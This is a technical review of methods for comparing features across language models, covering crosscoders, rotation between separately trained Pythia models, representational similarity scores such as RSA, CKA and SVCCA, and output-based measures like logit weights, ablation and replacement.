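Minder and colleagues applied the test to crosscoders for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which were not specific to the chat model. They then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, and most of its chat-only latents passed the test. This crosscoder has no penalty on vector length, so training doesn't favor shrinking a useful base vector. Splitting a concept across two latents also uses up two of the limited number that can be active.

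The researchers also tested whether these latents affect the chat model's behaviour. They added latents' chat contributions to the base model's activation, ran the chat model's later layers on the result, and measured how far the output probabilities remained from the chat model's own. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the half of the selected latents with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap over the first nine response tokens they measured, while adding the half with the lowest closed 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the highest Δ did no better than those with the lowest. So the length test picks out important latents when the crosscoder is trained with BatchTopK but not with L1, even though the two crosscoders captured about the same share of the overall difference between the models.

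Many of the surviving chat-only latents were easy to interpret. One responded to questions about the model's own feelings and experiences, another to false statements by the user, and several to different grounds for refusing a request. Minder and colleagues caution that the crosscoder can't distinguish between a concept the chat model learned from scratch and an old concept that now activates on different text. The old concept would also count as a new feature under activation similarity, although its direction may have already existed.

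### Nine Pythia models

McCann ran the most direct test so far of rotation between separately trained language models, comparing nine Pythia-70M models with different seeds. Van der Wal et al. (2025) released models of this kind, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. McCann's study is a single-author preprint by an independent researcher, so its results need more checking than those of an established experiment.

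McCann applied an SAE trained on one model to the activations of the others at seven points in the residual stream. Explained variance averaged between −2.11 and 0.75, and was negative at every point from the output of the third layer onward. After an orthogonal Procrustes fit, the same SAE's explained variance was between 0.85 and 0.99. The bracket-tracking transformers showed the same pattern, whether or not they had shared embeddings.

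But explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations it receives, so a high score doesn't show that individual features match. An SAE may reconstruct any activations well if they have roughly the right mean and covariance. On the bracket-tracking transformer, Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98. A rotation that only aligned the directions in which the activations vary most could therefore restore most of the score.

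McCann's other measurement is more informative about features. It applies one SAE to two models' activations on the same text and correlates each latent's activations across the two models. On Pythia, the average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. The rotation clearly recovers some real correspondence between the models, but it leaves a lot unexplained, since the correlations would all be 1 if the rotated activations were identical to the other model's. Differences between SAEs can't explain the shortfall, because the same SAE is used for both models.

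This result may come from the rotation, however. Wang and colleagues' best-match correlations between two Pythia models with different seeds averaged 0.725. The comparison is loose, since the models and SAEs differ and the best match among many candidates will score higher than a single fixed match. But it suggests that separately trained Pythia models share more features than one rotation can align.

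McCann makes the stronger claim that the fitted rotations are indistinguishable from uniformly random ones. Their average distance from the identity was 31.99, compared with √(2 × 512) = 32 for a random rotation, and their eigenvalues, which describe the angles through which a rotation turns, were spread evenly around the circle. The nearest reordering of the axes was also hardly closer than the identity. This is strong evidence that the models' axes are unrelated, which is what matters for cosines, but it doesn't establish that the rotations are uniformly random. A rotation that sends each axis to the next and the last to the first has a distance of exactly 32 and perfectly evenly spaced eigenvalues, but isn't random. The same shift carried out in some other set of axes would pass all three checks. The fitted rotations will also look more random than the true relation between the networks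 wherever the activations barely vary, because noise determines R there. McCann asks readers to scrutinise this claim more than the others in the post.

The paper's abstract states that the rotation transfers steering vectors, but the reported experiments add the vectors to other models without rotating them. On Pythia, the unrotated vectors changed the other models' outputs between 1.8 and 10 times as much as the original model's. McCann calls these effects inverted, but the measure, KL divergence, shows only how much the output probabilities changed, not in which direction. The post lists better steering after rotation as a prediction still to be tested.

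### A cosine that is too high

McCann also reports high raw cosine similarities between the decoder directions of the nine models. The mean maximum was between 0.91 and 0.93, and at the intermediate layers at least 99% of latents had a match above 0.5. With 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions, the best match for an unrelated direction should be only about 0.18.

The paper's explanation, that the decoder directions agree while the encoders read from a rotated frame, can't be right if one model's activations are a rotation R of the other's. An SAE reconstructs activations by adding up its decoder directions, so if the activations rotate, those directions must rotate too. A dictionary could resemble itself after an arbitrary rotation only if it had a latent near every possible direction. For cosines of 0.92 in 512 dimensions, that would take more than 10^200 latents.

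A shared starting point, like that of the archetypal SAEs, would explain the numbers much better if training moved the directions only a little. It may have moved them little, since the Pythia SAEs trained on only 65,536 tokens, or 16 for each latent. Without a shared start, near-total agreement between different networks would also be surprising, because Paulo and Belrose found far less agreement between SAEs trained on a single network, even allowing for their stricter threshold and larger SAEs. The paper and its appendices don't state how the SAEs were initialised, so a shared start is only a possible explanation.

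An easy way to test whether the shared start produced the raw cosines would be to train the SAEs from separate seeds. If it did, the cosines should fall to about 0.18. McCann gives the cosines only before rotation, and computing them after applying R would also help. Directions that depend on the models should then line up better, while the cosines between directions left over from the shared start should fall to chance, because R would move one set away from the other.

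None of this affects the failure of raw transfer or the recovery after rotation, because those results depend on the activations and on one SAE at a time. It does undermine the paper's broader criticism of earlier research. McCann writes that studies of universality, including Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, reported raw decoder cosines above 0.9 between models and took them as evidence of shared features. But *Towards Monosemanticity* correlated activations to compare two transformers, as did Wang and colleagues. Chen and colleagues also describe Anthropic's measure as based on correlation. Paulo and Belrose compared decoder directions, but only within one network, where no rotation can interfere.

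## Comparing the relations among features

A rotation preserves the angles between a network's own features, so we can check whether a feature has the same relation to the other features in both networks, even if the networks have different widths. We need to pair the features across the networks to know which angle in one corresponds to which angle in the other.

Suppose network A represents French text by the direction (1, 0), French legal text by (0.8, 0.6) and legal text in general by (0, 1). Network B represents them by (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). Each direction in A is at right angles to its counterpart in B, so all three raw cosines between counterparts are zero. The cosines inside each network are identical:

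| Two features | Cosine in A | Cosine in B |
|---|---|---|
| French and French legal | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| French legal and legal | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| French and legal | 0 | 0 |

### Three scores for an arrangement

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare how brain regions respond to a shared set of stimuli. To apply it to features, we list the n paired directions in the same order for both networks and calculate the distance between every two directions in the same network:

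D_ij = ‖d_i − d_j‖

RSA = the rank correlation between D_ij in A and D_ij in B, over all i < j

A rank correlation replaces each number with its position in the ordering, so the score is 1 whenever the distances have the same order in both networks. For directions of length one, D_ij² = 2 − 2 cos(d_i, d_j), so ranking the distances is the same as ranking the cosines in reverse.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the dot products themselves. Put A's directions in the rows of a matrix X and B's in the rows of Y, and subtract each column's mean from that column. Then K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ are n × n tables of dot products, and

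CKA = Σ_ij K_ij L_ij / √(Σ_ij K_ij² × Σ_ij L_ij²)

This is the cosine between the two tables, each read as one long list. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA as a way to compare networks and pointed out that the numerator also equals the sum of squared dot products between every column of X and every column of Y.

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first reduces each matrix to the few directions along which its rows vary most. It then finds a weighted sum of A's remaining coordinates and a weighted sum of B's that are as strongly correlated as possible across the n pairs. It repeats this for further sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Because the weights can take any value, stretching or rotating either matrix within the directions kept doesn't change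 the score. SVCCA can give two networks a perfect score even if the angles between their features differ, so it tests a looser kind of agreement than RSA or CKA.

Kornblith and colleagues proved that a score unchanged by every invertible linear map can't distinguish between representations with at least as many dimensions as rows. With 24 features in 512 dimensions, for example, canonical correlation without the initial reduction would find a perfect match between any two sets of directions in general position.

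Researchers usually apply these scores to matrices in which each row contains a layer's activations on one input, such as a sentence or picture. The score then compares how two layers arrange the same inputs. When the rows are decoder directions instead, the same formulas compare how two networks arrange their features.

### Latents from different language models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied RSA and SVCCA to decoder directions, and later revised the work to include larger models. They compared SAEs on the residual streams of two language models in five steps:

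1. Pair each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other that has the highest activation correlation with it.
2. Drop pairs with a correlation below 0.1, pairs whose strongest activations include punctuation, spaces, line breaks or padding, and pairs with no word in common among their five strongest activations.
3. Drop pairs in which several latents share a partner.
4. Put the remaining decoder directions in matching order and compute SVCCA and RSA.
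5. Shuffle the partners, usually 100 times, and compute how often a shuffled score reaches the real one.

After filtering, about 20% of the feature pairs typically remained. At most 1% of the shuffles scored as high as the real pairing for nearly all pairs of layers, except those involving the first layer. Scores were highest between middle layers. Between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.009 and 0.0004 for shuffled partners. Between Gemma 1 2B and its chat version, both at layer 12, SVCCA was 0.84 and RSA was 0.25. Between Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B at layer 25, SVCCA was 0.3, even though Lan and colleagues kept only 7% of the feature pairs.

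RSA scores were much lower than SVCCA scores throughout. One likely reason is that most decoder directions in a wide layer are nearly at right angles, so most of the distances between them are almost equal and small differences between SAEs can change their order. RSA was higher for some groups of closely related features, reaching 0.76 for 32 pairs of latents that respond to month names in the two Pythia models below.

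Lan and colleagues also scored latents by subject. They used lists of keywords to pick out the latents for each subject and shuffled partners only within that group:

| Subject | Pythia-70M layer 3 and 160M layer 5: SVCCA (shuffled) | Gemma 1 2B layer 12 and Gemma 2 2B layer 14: SVCCA (shuffled) |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.46 (0.06) |
| Calendar | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Nature | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.30 (0.11) |
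| Countries | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.17) |
| People and roles | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Emotions | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.12) |

The shuffled scores are higher for smaller groups. The time group had 228 pairs in both comparisons, while the emotions group in Pythia had 24, so the raw scores of 0.83 for emotions and 0.59 for time are not directly comparable. The score for the countries group in Gemma, which had 21 pairs, was not statistically significant by the usual test.

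To test whether the agreement came from what the networks had learned, Lan and colleagues compared SAEs trained on Pythia-70M with SAEs trained on a copy whose weights were random except for the embeddings. The scores were very low, which is evidence that text alone doesn't produce the similarity, although only about 1% of the pairs remained after filtering.

Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. SVCCA reached 0.73 between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one, while RSA peaked at 0.22. With shuffled partners, SVCCA scores were between 0.005 and 0.034. Allowing several latents to share a partner lowered the SVCCA peak only to 0.69. These results agree well with those of Lan and colleagues, but they come from the same two models and much the same method, so they provide little evidence about other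 model families.

In one of Son and colleagues' tests on combined subjects, SVCCA was 0.03 for latents about countries or people, below the 0.13 for shuffled partners. They suggest that the models rarely group countries with people during training. But the choice of layers may be responsible, because this test compared layer 10 of one model with layer 19 of the other. With layer 10 of both models, SVCCA was 0.62 for latents about emotions or time and 0.63 for latents about nature or people.

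### What a high score leaves open

A high score doesn't establish that any particular pair is correct. In the three-feature example, RSA and CKA are both 1 with the right pairing. If we pair French in A with legal in B and vice versa, RSA falls to 0.5 but CKA is still 0.95. CKA stays high because the French and legal directions are roughly opposite after we subtract the mean, so swapping them changes the table of dot products very little.

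Every pair can be wrong without lowering the score. Lan and colleagues cite earlier work that found features for the months arranged in a circle in several language models. Suppose two networks each have twelve such features, evenly spaced. If we pair January with February, February with March and so on, every distance still matches, and RSA, CKA and SVCCA all equal 1. We can identify the correct pairs only from the features' activations.

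Conversely, features can respond to similar inputs without being arranged similarly. Lan and colleagues found sets of feature pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA of only 0.03. For layer 2 of Pythia-70M and layer 3 of Pythia-160M, removing the pairs with shared partners raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35. Son and colleagues found the highest average activation correlation, 0.74 after filtering, between layer 22 of the smaller Gemma model and layer 39 of the larger one, where SVCCA was comparatively low.

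The filters also affect what the scores mean. Lan and colleagues argue that latents active on punctuation are easy to mismatch. A latent active on the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" may represent names, while one active on the mark in "that cat ate!" may represent food. In a test with two SAEs on one small model, removing latents for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94. Removing latents for seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73, so the increase doesn't come simply from having fewer pairs.

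But this doesn't show that the removed latents were mismatched. They may be real features that the two SAEs arrange differently, in which case filtering removes disagreement from the result. Lan and colleagues adopted one-to-one pairs partly because these gave higher scores in most comparisons. Shuffling the partners can't correct for this selection, because it happens after the filtering. The high scores therefore apply to the minority of latents that respond to the same recognisable words, and are little evidence about the roughly 80% that the filters removed.

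Those latents also activate fairly often. Lan and colleagues paired the Pythia latents on only 30,000 tokens, in which a latent active once in 10,000 tokens would activate about three times. Using 90,000 tokens gave similar results, but that is still too few to pair rare latents reliably.

A lower score between two networks can also reflect poorly trained SAEs, as with activation similarity. Two SAEs that Lan and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M with different seeds had an average SVCCA of only 0.376 at the same layer, below the 0.70 between two different Gemma models. They had trained these SAEs on 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the Pythia SAEs in their main experiments.

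### A few directions can dominate

In *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt tested how much of a layer has to change before these scores show a difference. They used BERT, an older language model, with sentences as rows. They deleted a layer's principal components, the directions along which its activations vary, starting with the smallest, and compared what remained with the original layer.

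In BERT's last layer, 97% of the components had to be deleted before CKA measured a larger difference than it does between two copies of BERT trained with different seeds. By then, a simple classifier that predicted a sentence's sentiment from the layer had fallen from 80% accuracy to 63%, when guessing would give 50%.

The formula explains why. Suppose two layers vary along the same directions, by amounts s₁, s₂, … in one and t₁, t₂, … in the other, and arrange the rows in the same way along each. CKA then reduces to

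Σ s_i² t_i² / √(Σ s_i⁴ × Σ t_i⁴)

The fourth powers give the largest directions most of the weight. Suppose a layer has an amount of 10 along one direction and 1 along each of 99 others. Deleting those 99 removes about half of the layer's variance, but CKA between the original and the remainder is still 0.995. The same can happen when the rows are decoder directions. If these divide mainly into latents for code and latents for prose, two networks that share this division can have a high CKA even if the latents within each group are arranged quite differently.

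Scores based on canonical correlation have almost the opposite weakness, since they can give minor directions as much weight as major ones. Ding and colleagues tested a relative of SVCCA that weights the correlations by importance. It rated layer 7 of one copy of BERT as less similar to layer 7 of another copy than to any other layer of its own copy. The distance that remains after an orthogonal Procrustes fit was more consistent across their tests. When copies of BERT differed only in their fine-tuning seed, all three scores partly tracked how much the copies differed in accuracy on unusual inputs (rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.57). The correlations were below 0.25 when the pretraining seed varied too.

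*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) later compared more measures, running 24 of them through six tests on networks for language, images and graphs. In one test, some networks were trained on data with an added clue that gave away the answer, and others on data where the clue was less reliable or useless. A good measure should rate networks from the same group as more alike than networks from different groups. On one family of image classifiers, CKA and RSA separated the groups perfectly, scoring 1, while SVCCA scored 0.55. On BERT, no measure scored above 0.64, and CKA scored 0.38.

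Over all six tests in the ReSi benchmark, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. RSA and SVCCA generally didn't stand out. These results favour CKA for language models, but ReSi compares only final layers, with inputs as rows. We don't know whether the ranking would be the same for arrangements of features.

### Correcting CKA for chance

Ordinary CKA is also well above zero for unrelated matrices when they have many columns and few rows. The reason is that the diagonal of each table contains every row's dot product with itself, which is always positive. For random matrices with n rows and widths p₁ and p₂, an approximation that Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote can be written as

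CKA ≈ √( p₁ / (p₁ + n + 1) × p₂ / (p₂ + n + 1) )

This gives 0.96 for 24 random directions in each of two Pythia models, with widths of 512 and 768, and 0.17 for 3,000 directions. A small group of features could therefore appear to have almost the same arrangement in two networks by chance.

The correction sets the diagonals of XXᵀ and YYᵀ to zero and adjusts for the rows' average levels. If K and L now stand for these tables, k_i and l_i for the sums of their rows, and S_K and S_L for the sums of all their entries, the formula in *MIRCID* (2026), a paper on drug modelling, becomes

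h(K, L) = [ Σ_ij K_ij L_ij + S_K S_L / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σ_i k_i l_i / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

debiased CKA = h(K, L) / √(h(K, K) × h(L, L))

Debiased CKA gives unrelated matrices a score of about zero on average, and individual scores can be negative. Murphy and colleagues tested both versions of CKA by comparing image classifiers with recordings of people's brains. When they shuffled the recordings so that these no longer matched the pictures, ordinary CKA hardly changed, while the debiased score was zero.

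Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that searching many pairs of layers for the best score raises the result further. They recommend shuffling the rows repeatedly and rerunning the whole search after each shuffle. This concern applies to the peak scores in the Gemma comparisons, but the shuffled scores were at most 0.034, so it is implausible that the search alone produced an SVCCA of 0.73.

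Gröger and colleagues applied their correction to earlier evidence that larger networks arrange inputs more similarly. The trend largely disappeared for scores such as CKA, but agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbours remained, even between vision and language models. We could test features the same way, by counting how many of a feature's ten nearest neighbours in one network are paired with its ten nearest in the other. With 3,000 paired features, about 0.3% of these neighbours would match by chance, whatever the width of the networks.

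## Output similarity: whether two features change the output in the same way

We can't determine how later layers use a feature from its activations or its direction. To compare two features' effects on the output, researchers can correlate their logit weights, compare the results of ablating or amplifying each one, or replace one with the other and measure how much the model's performance drops.

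### Correlating logit weights

The quickest measure needs only the weights. For a feature with direction d in the residual stream, the logit weights are

ℓ = W_U d

where W_U is the output matrix, with one row for each token. A token's score is also called its logit. The comparison takes three steps:

1. Multiply each feature's direction by its own network's output matrix. If the feature is a direction among the neurons of a feedforward layer, first apply the weights that carry those neurons' activations into the residual stream.
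2. Keep the tokens that both vocabularies contain and put them in the same order.
3. Compute the correlation of the two lists:

s(A, B) = r(ℓ_A, ℓ_B)

Here r is the Pearson correlation used for activations, but computed over shared tokens instead of inputs. Subtracting the means discards no information about the output probabilities, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change them.

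This measure needs no alignment map, because rotating a network's residual stream leaves W_U d unchanged. The networks can even have different widths.

For example, suppose two networks share a vocabulary of five tokens. Network A has two dimensions, and feature A has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The row of A's output matrix for "cat" is (1, 3), so the logit weight of "cat" is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3. Network B has three dimensions, feature B has the direction (0, 0, 1), and the row for "cat" is (4, 1, 2), which gives a logit weight of 2. Suppose the full lists are:

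| Token | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| the | −1 | −2 |
| of | −2 | −1 |
| cat | 3 | 2 |
| dog | 2 | 3 |
| law | −2 | −2 |

Both lists have a mean of zero. The squares add up to 22 in each list and the products add up to 20, so the correlation is 20/22, or 0.91. The cosine between the two directions is undefined, but both features promote words for pets.

The Anthropic researchers who compared two one-layer transformers called this correlation logit weight similarity. These models are well suited to the measure because only a normalisation step and fixed matrices lie between the features and the output. Still, many pairs with high activation similarity had low logit weight similarity. The activations of the two Arabic latents had a correlation of 0.91, but their logit weights had a correlation of only 0.23. In the most extreme case, two latents both responded to "pone", an abbreviation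 for the journal PLOS One in citations. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights were negatively correlated.

Yet both "pone" latents strongly promote the full stop that comes next in such citations. The disagreement comes from the rest of the vocabulary, where the logit weights are small and seem to be mostly interference between overlapping features. For example, two features might both raise the logits of the same 100 tokens by 10, in a vocabulary of 50,000, while each also adds an unrelated random amount with a standard deviation of 1 to every logit. The correlation between their logit weights would then be only 0.17, although they promote the same tokens. Most of the small weights have no practical effect, because raising a logit by 3 multiplies a token's odds by about 20, but a token with a probability of one in a billion is still extremely unlikely after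 that.

The researchers therefore tried a score that counts only the tokens that actually occur. At each position t in a text, they multiplied the latent's activation by its logit weight for the next token:

a(t) = z(t) × ℓ(next token)

They called the correlation between two latents' lists of these products attribution similarity. It agreed closely with activation similarity, and they concluded that activation similarity was a good stand-in for both kinds of similarity in their one-layer transformers. Some of this agreement is expected, because the activation z(t) is a factor in every product. The result is still useful, since two latents with the same activations but opposite effects on the next token would have had a negative attribution similarity.

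### Ablating or amplifying each feature

To include the layers that logit weights skip, we have to edit the network and run it:

1. Run a shared set of inputs through the network and record the log-probability of every vocabulary token at each position.
2. Run the inputs again with the feature ablated (z d subtracted from the layer's activation) or amplified (αd added, for some strength α).
3. Subtract the first result from the second. The difference δ(t) is the feature's effect at position t, with one number for each vocabulary token.
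4. Repeat this for the other feature in its own network and compare the two sets of effects.

Two scores are natural for the last step:

cosine = Σ_t δ_A(t) · δ_B(t) / √(Σ_t ‖δ_A(t)‖² × Σ_t ‖δ_B(t)‖²)

error = Σ_t ‖δ_B(t) − δ_A(t)‖² / Σ_t ‖δ_A(t)‖²

If feature B always has exactly half of feature A's effect, the cosine is 1 and the error is 0.25. The cosine is enough if the edit can be rescaled. The error also penalises an effect of the wrong size. Li uses it to compare ablations between SAEs on one vision encoder. Either score can weight each token by its original probability, so that thousands of implausible tokens don't dominate.

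Ablating an SAE latent by replacing the layer's activation h with an edited reconstruction would change the output even if the latent did nothing, because an SAE never reconstructs a layer perfectly. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) avoids this by setting the chosen latents to zero, decoding, and adding the original reconstruction error back. For a single latent, the result is exactly h − z d, where z is the latent's activation and d is its decoder vector.

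The choice of positions also matters, because attention carries information forward, so an ablation at one token can change predictions at later tokens. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) measures how ablating a latent changes a language model's next-token distribution, and compares the effects at different positions. Comparing two features requires using the same rule to choose positions for both, because otherwise a difference between the rules could look like a difference between the features.

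Ablation is also uninformative on inputs where the feature is inactive. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matched the latents of two SAEs to 22 known features by direction and then ablated each match. In the worse SAE, 17 of the matches never became active when their feature was present on its own, so ablating them changed nothing. The same happened with two matches in the better SAE, although their cosine similarity with the known features was above 0.9999. Reports of zero effect should therefore include the number of inputs on which the latent was active, so that readers can tell whether the latent had no effect when active or was never active in the test.

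Amplification avoids the problem because we can add a direction on any input. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) used a version called TokenChange in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. They ran 32 random passages of 32 tokens through a model, fixed a feature's activation at a high value, and averaged the change in each token's logit over all positions. They then used the most affected tokens to describe the feature. Correlating the average changes for two features would give a similarity score much like the correlation of logit weights, but it would include the effects of later layers.

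### Replacing a feature with its match

Replacement tests directly whether one feature can do the other's job. For latent i and its match j in a second SAE on the same layer, the edited activation is

h′ = h − z_i d_i + z′_j d′_j

We run the remaining layers on h′ and measure how much the prediction error rises, or we measure how much worse h′ is as an approximation of h. The rise in prediction error, or loss, is hard to interpret alone. If a feature matters little, even a useless replacement will barely raise the loss. A better score compares replacement with deletion:

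recovered share = (loss after deletion − loss after replacement) / (loss after deletion − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 3.70, deleting the feature raises it to 3.80, and replacing the feature with its match gives 3.72. The match then scores 80%, because it removes 80% of the increase caused by deletion. A match that raises the loss more than deletion does gets a negative score. If deletion doesn't measurably raise the loss, this test can't be used to assess the match.

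Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, ran a replacement test between different layers of one model. It therefore tests whether features persist through a network and provides no evidence about separately trained networks. They paired features by optimal transport, which here compares the contexts in which two features are most active, and by several older methods. For each comparison they sampled 100 pairs, had a language model judge whether the descriptions of the two features were similar, and measured the loss after replacement. The results for neighbouring layers were:

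| Pairing method | GPT-2, layers 5 and 6: similar pairs | Loss | Gemma 2 2B, layers 12 and 13: similar pairs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 68.2% | 3.775 | 58.6% | 2.74784 |
| Cosine of decoder directions | 66.2% | 3.774 | 20.4% | 2.74774 |
| Distance between decoder vectors | 55.6% | 3.776 | 17.2% | 2.74781 |
| Estimated causal influence | 8.6% | 3.785 | 27.2% | 2.74804 |

Cao and colleagues take the low losses as evidence that their method finds features with the same functional role. But on Gemma, the losses of all four methods are within 0.0003 of each other, while the share of similar pairs ranges from 17% to 59%. The method with the lowest loss has a similar match for only a fifth of its features. Either most of the matches judged different are good replacements, or the test can hardly distinguish good replacements from bad ones.

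The second explanation seems more likely. Sparse features are inactive on most tokens, so swapping a few of them leaves most predictions unchanged whatever the replacements are. The test did detect some bad matches between layers further apart. Between layers 5 and 11 of GPT-2, matches chosen by estimated causal influence gave a loss of 3.955, compared with 3.806 for optimal transport. But a method that chained cosine matches through the layers in between gave a loss of 3.808, even though only 7.8% of its pairs were similar. The main results don't include random matches or deletion, which would show how far apart the methods' losses could be. Measuring loss only on tokens where one of the two features is active would also make the test more sensitive.

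### What the networks must share

The measures place quite different demands on the two networks:

| Measure | Shared inputs | Alignment map | Shared output vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of logit weights | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Effects of ablation or amplification | Needed | Not needed | Needed for a token-by-token comparison |
| Replacement | Needed | Needed between separate networks | Not needed |

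Replacement needs an alignment map because it writes a direction from one network into the activation space of the other. It doesn't need a shared output vocabulary, since only one network produces the output. Both networks still have to process the same text, with their tokens aligned, because replacement uses the matching feature's activation at each position.

When two models have different vocabularies, correlating logit weights over the shared tokens can leave out the tokens a feature affects most. For example, if one model has a single token for "internationally" and the other splits it into three, the comparison omits that token, even for a feature that mainly promotes it. It therefore helps to report how many of each feature's strongest tokens are in the shared vocabulary. If few are, the correlation mostly reflects the features' weaker effects on other tokens.

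Ablation allows a better solution, because both models assign a probability to the same text even if they split it into different tokens. We can add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each span between shared boundaries and compare how much ablating each feature changes the totals. Suppose one model splits "internationally" into three tokens, whose log-probabilities add up to −4.6 before the ablation and −5.7 after it. The other splits it into two tokens, with totals of −4.2 and −5.2. The effects, −1.1 and −1.0, are directly comparable. However, this method only measures effects on words that occur in the text, not on other words that the features might have promoted.

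Some features have effects that no list of words describes well. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of features that represent a token's position in the text. We can still compute a correlation over the vocabulary for two such features, but it may reflect little of what they do.

### Features that respond to one thing and promote another

If features always promoted the kind of text that activates them, activation similarity would be enough and we wouldn't need these other measures. This is nearly true in one-layer transformers. Anthropic researchers gave a language model an explanation of each latent, based on the text that activates it, and asked the model to pick out the tokens that the latent promotes. The model was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

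The link between the text that activates a feature and the words it promotes is looser in larger models. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active mainly on text about business and competition but promotes words to do with war, which helps predict phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A feature in another network might be active on the same business text but promote words for profit, and the two would look the same by activation similarity.

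To see how common such cases are, they compared two descriptions of each of 100 latents from Gemma 2 2B, one based on the inputs that activate the latent and the other on its logit weights. The descriptions were similar for 41 latents. For 23, the logit weights suggested a broader version of the same concept, and for another 23, the two descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together. For the remaining 13, the descriptions had no clear relation. The sample included only latents whose descriptions had both passed accuracy tests, so it may not represent latents in general.

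One of those tests measures how well a description fits a feature's effect. The researchers generated text with the feature amplified and with each of two random features amplified, then asked a language model which of the three sets of text matched the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For latents in Gemma's residual stream, the choice was correct 49.2% of the time with descriptions based on activating inputs and 56.5% with descriptions based on logit weights. Input-based descriptions did better when the task was to predict which inputs activate a feature. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they passed that test 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for descriptions based on logit weights.

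Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each latent a separate score for its inputs and its outputs. Both scores use the 20 tokens with the highest logit weights. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20. For the output score, they amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens in the model's prediction. If this token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, then

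P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with the latent amplified − P without it

In Gemma 2 2B, a layer 8 latent that responds to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.822 and an output score of 0.000005. A layer 22 latent whose top tokens were "hair" and its variants had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. Moderately amplifying the layer 22 latent produced fluent text about a girl's hair.

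Among 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, few had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the network, input scores tended to be high and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern was reversed, and in between both scores were low. A low output score means only that amplifying the latent on one short prompt doesn't promote the tokens with the highest logit weights. The latent could still have a large effect on other tokens by acting through later layers.

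This distinction matters when choosing latents for steering. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average result at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from 0.293 to 0.546. Prompting alone scored 1.075. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that choosing latents only by how their activations relate to the target behaviour does not give the best possible steering.

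Output measures can also help with features that activate too rarely for activation similarity. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took latents from Gemma 2 2B with no known activating text and built prompts from the tokens that each latent promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of such latents in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in the feedforward layers. Most successful prompts consisted of a start-of-text marker and a single token. Because each latent had well over a thousand prompts, one activation is weak evidence of what the latent represents, but it gives researchers a starting point for finding test inputs.

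### Where output measures go wrong

The "primary" latent shows why logit weights are a poor guide in early layers. Its highest logit weights are for variants of "primary", so we would expect amplifying it to make the model write that word. Instead, strong amplification made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from the word "primary". Adding a direction d to an early layer changes the logits by roughly

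W_U (d + r(d))

where r(d) is everything that the later layers add to the residual stream in response to d. Logit weights keep only the first term. Two networks could have latents for "primary" with very similar logit weights, simply because both directions still resemble the word itself, and use them quite differently.

Logit weights can also be misleading in later layers. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in separately trained GPT-2 models that act through the final normalisation and make the whole prediction more or less certain. Other neurons make an attention head attend to the first token, which in effect switches the head off. Logit weights capture neither effect. To measure such effects, we can ablate or amplify the features and run the later layers, at least for a sample of pairs at each depth. Where the results agree with the logit weights, we can use logit weights alone for the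 remaining pairs.

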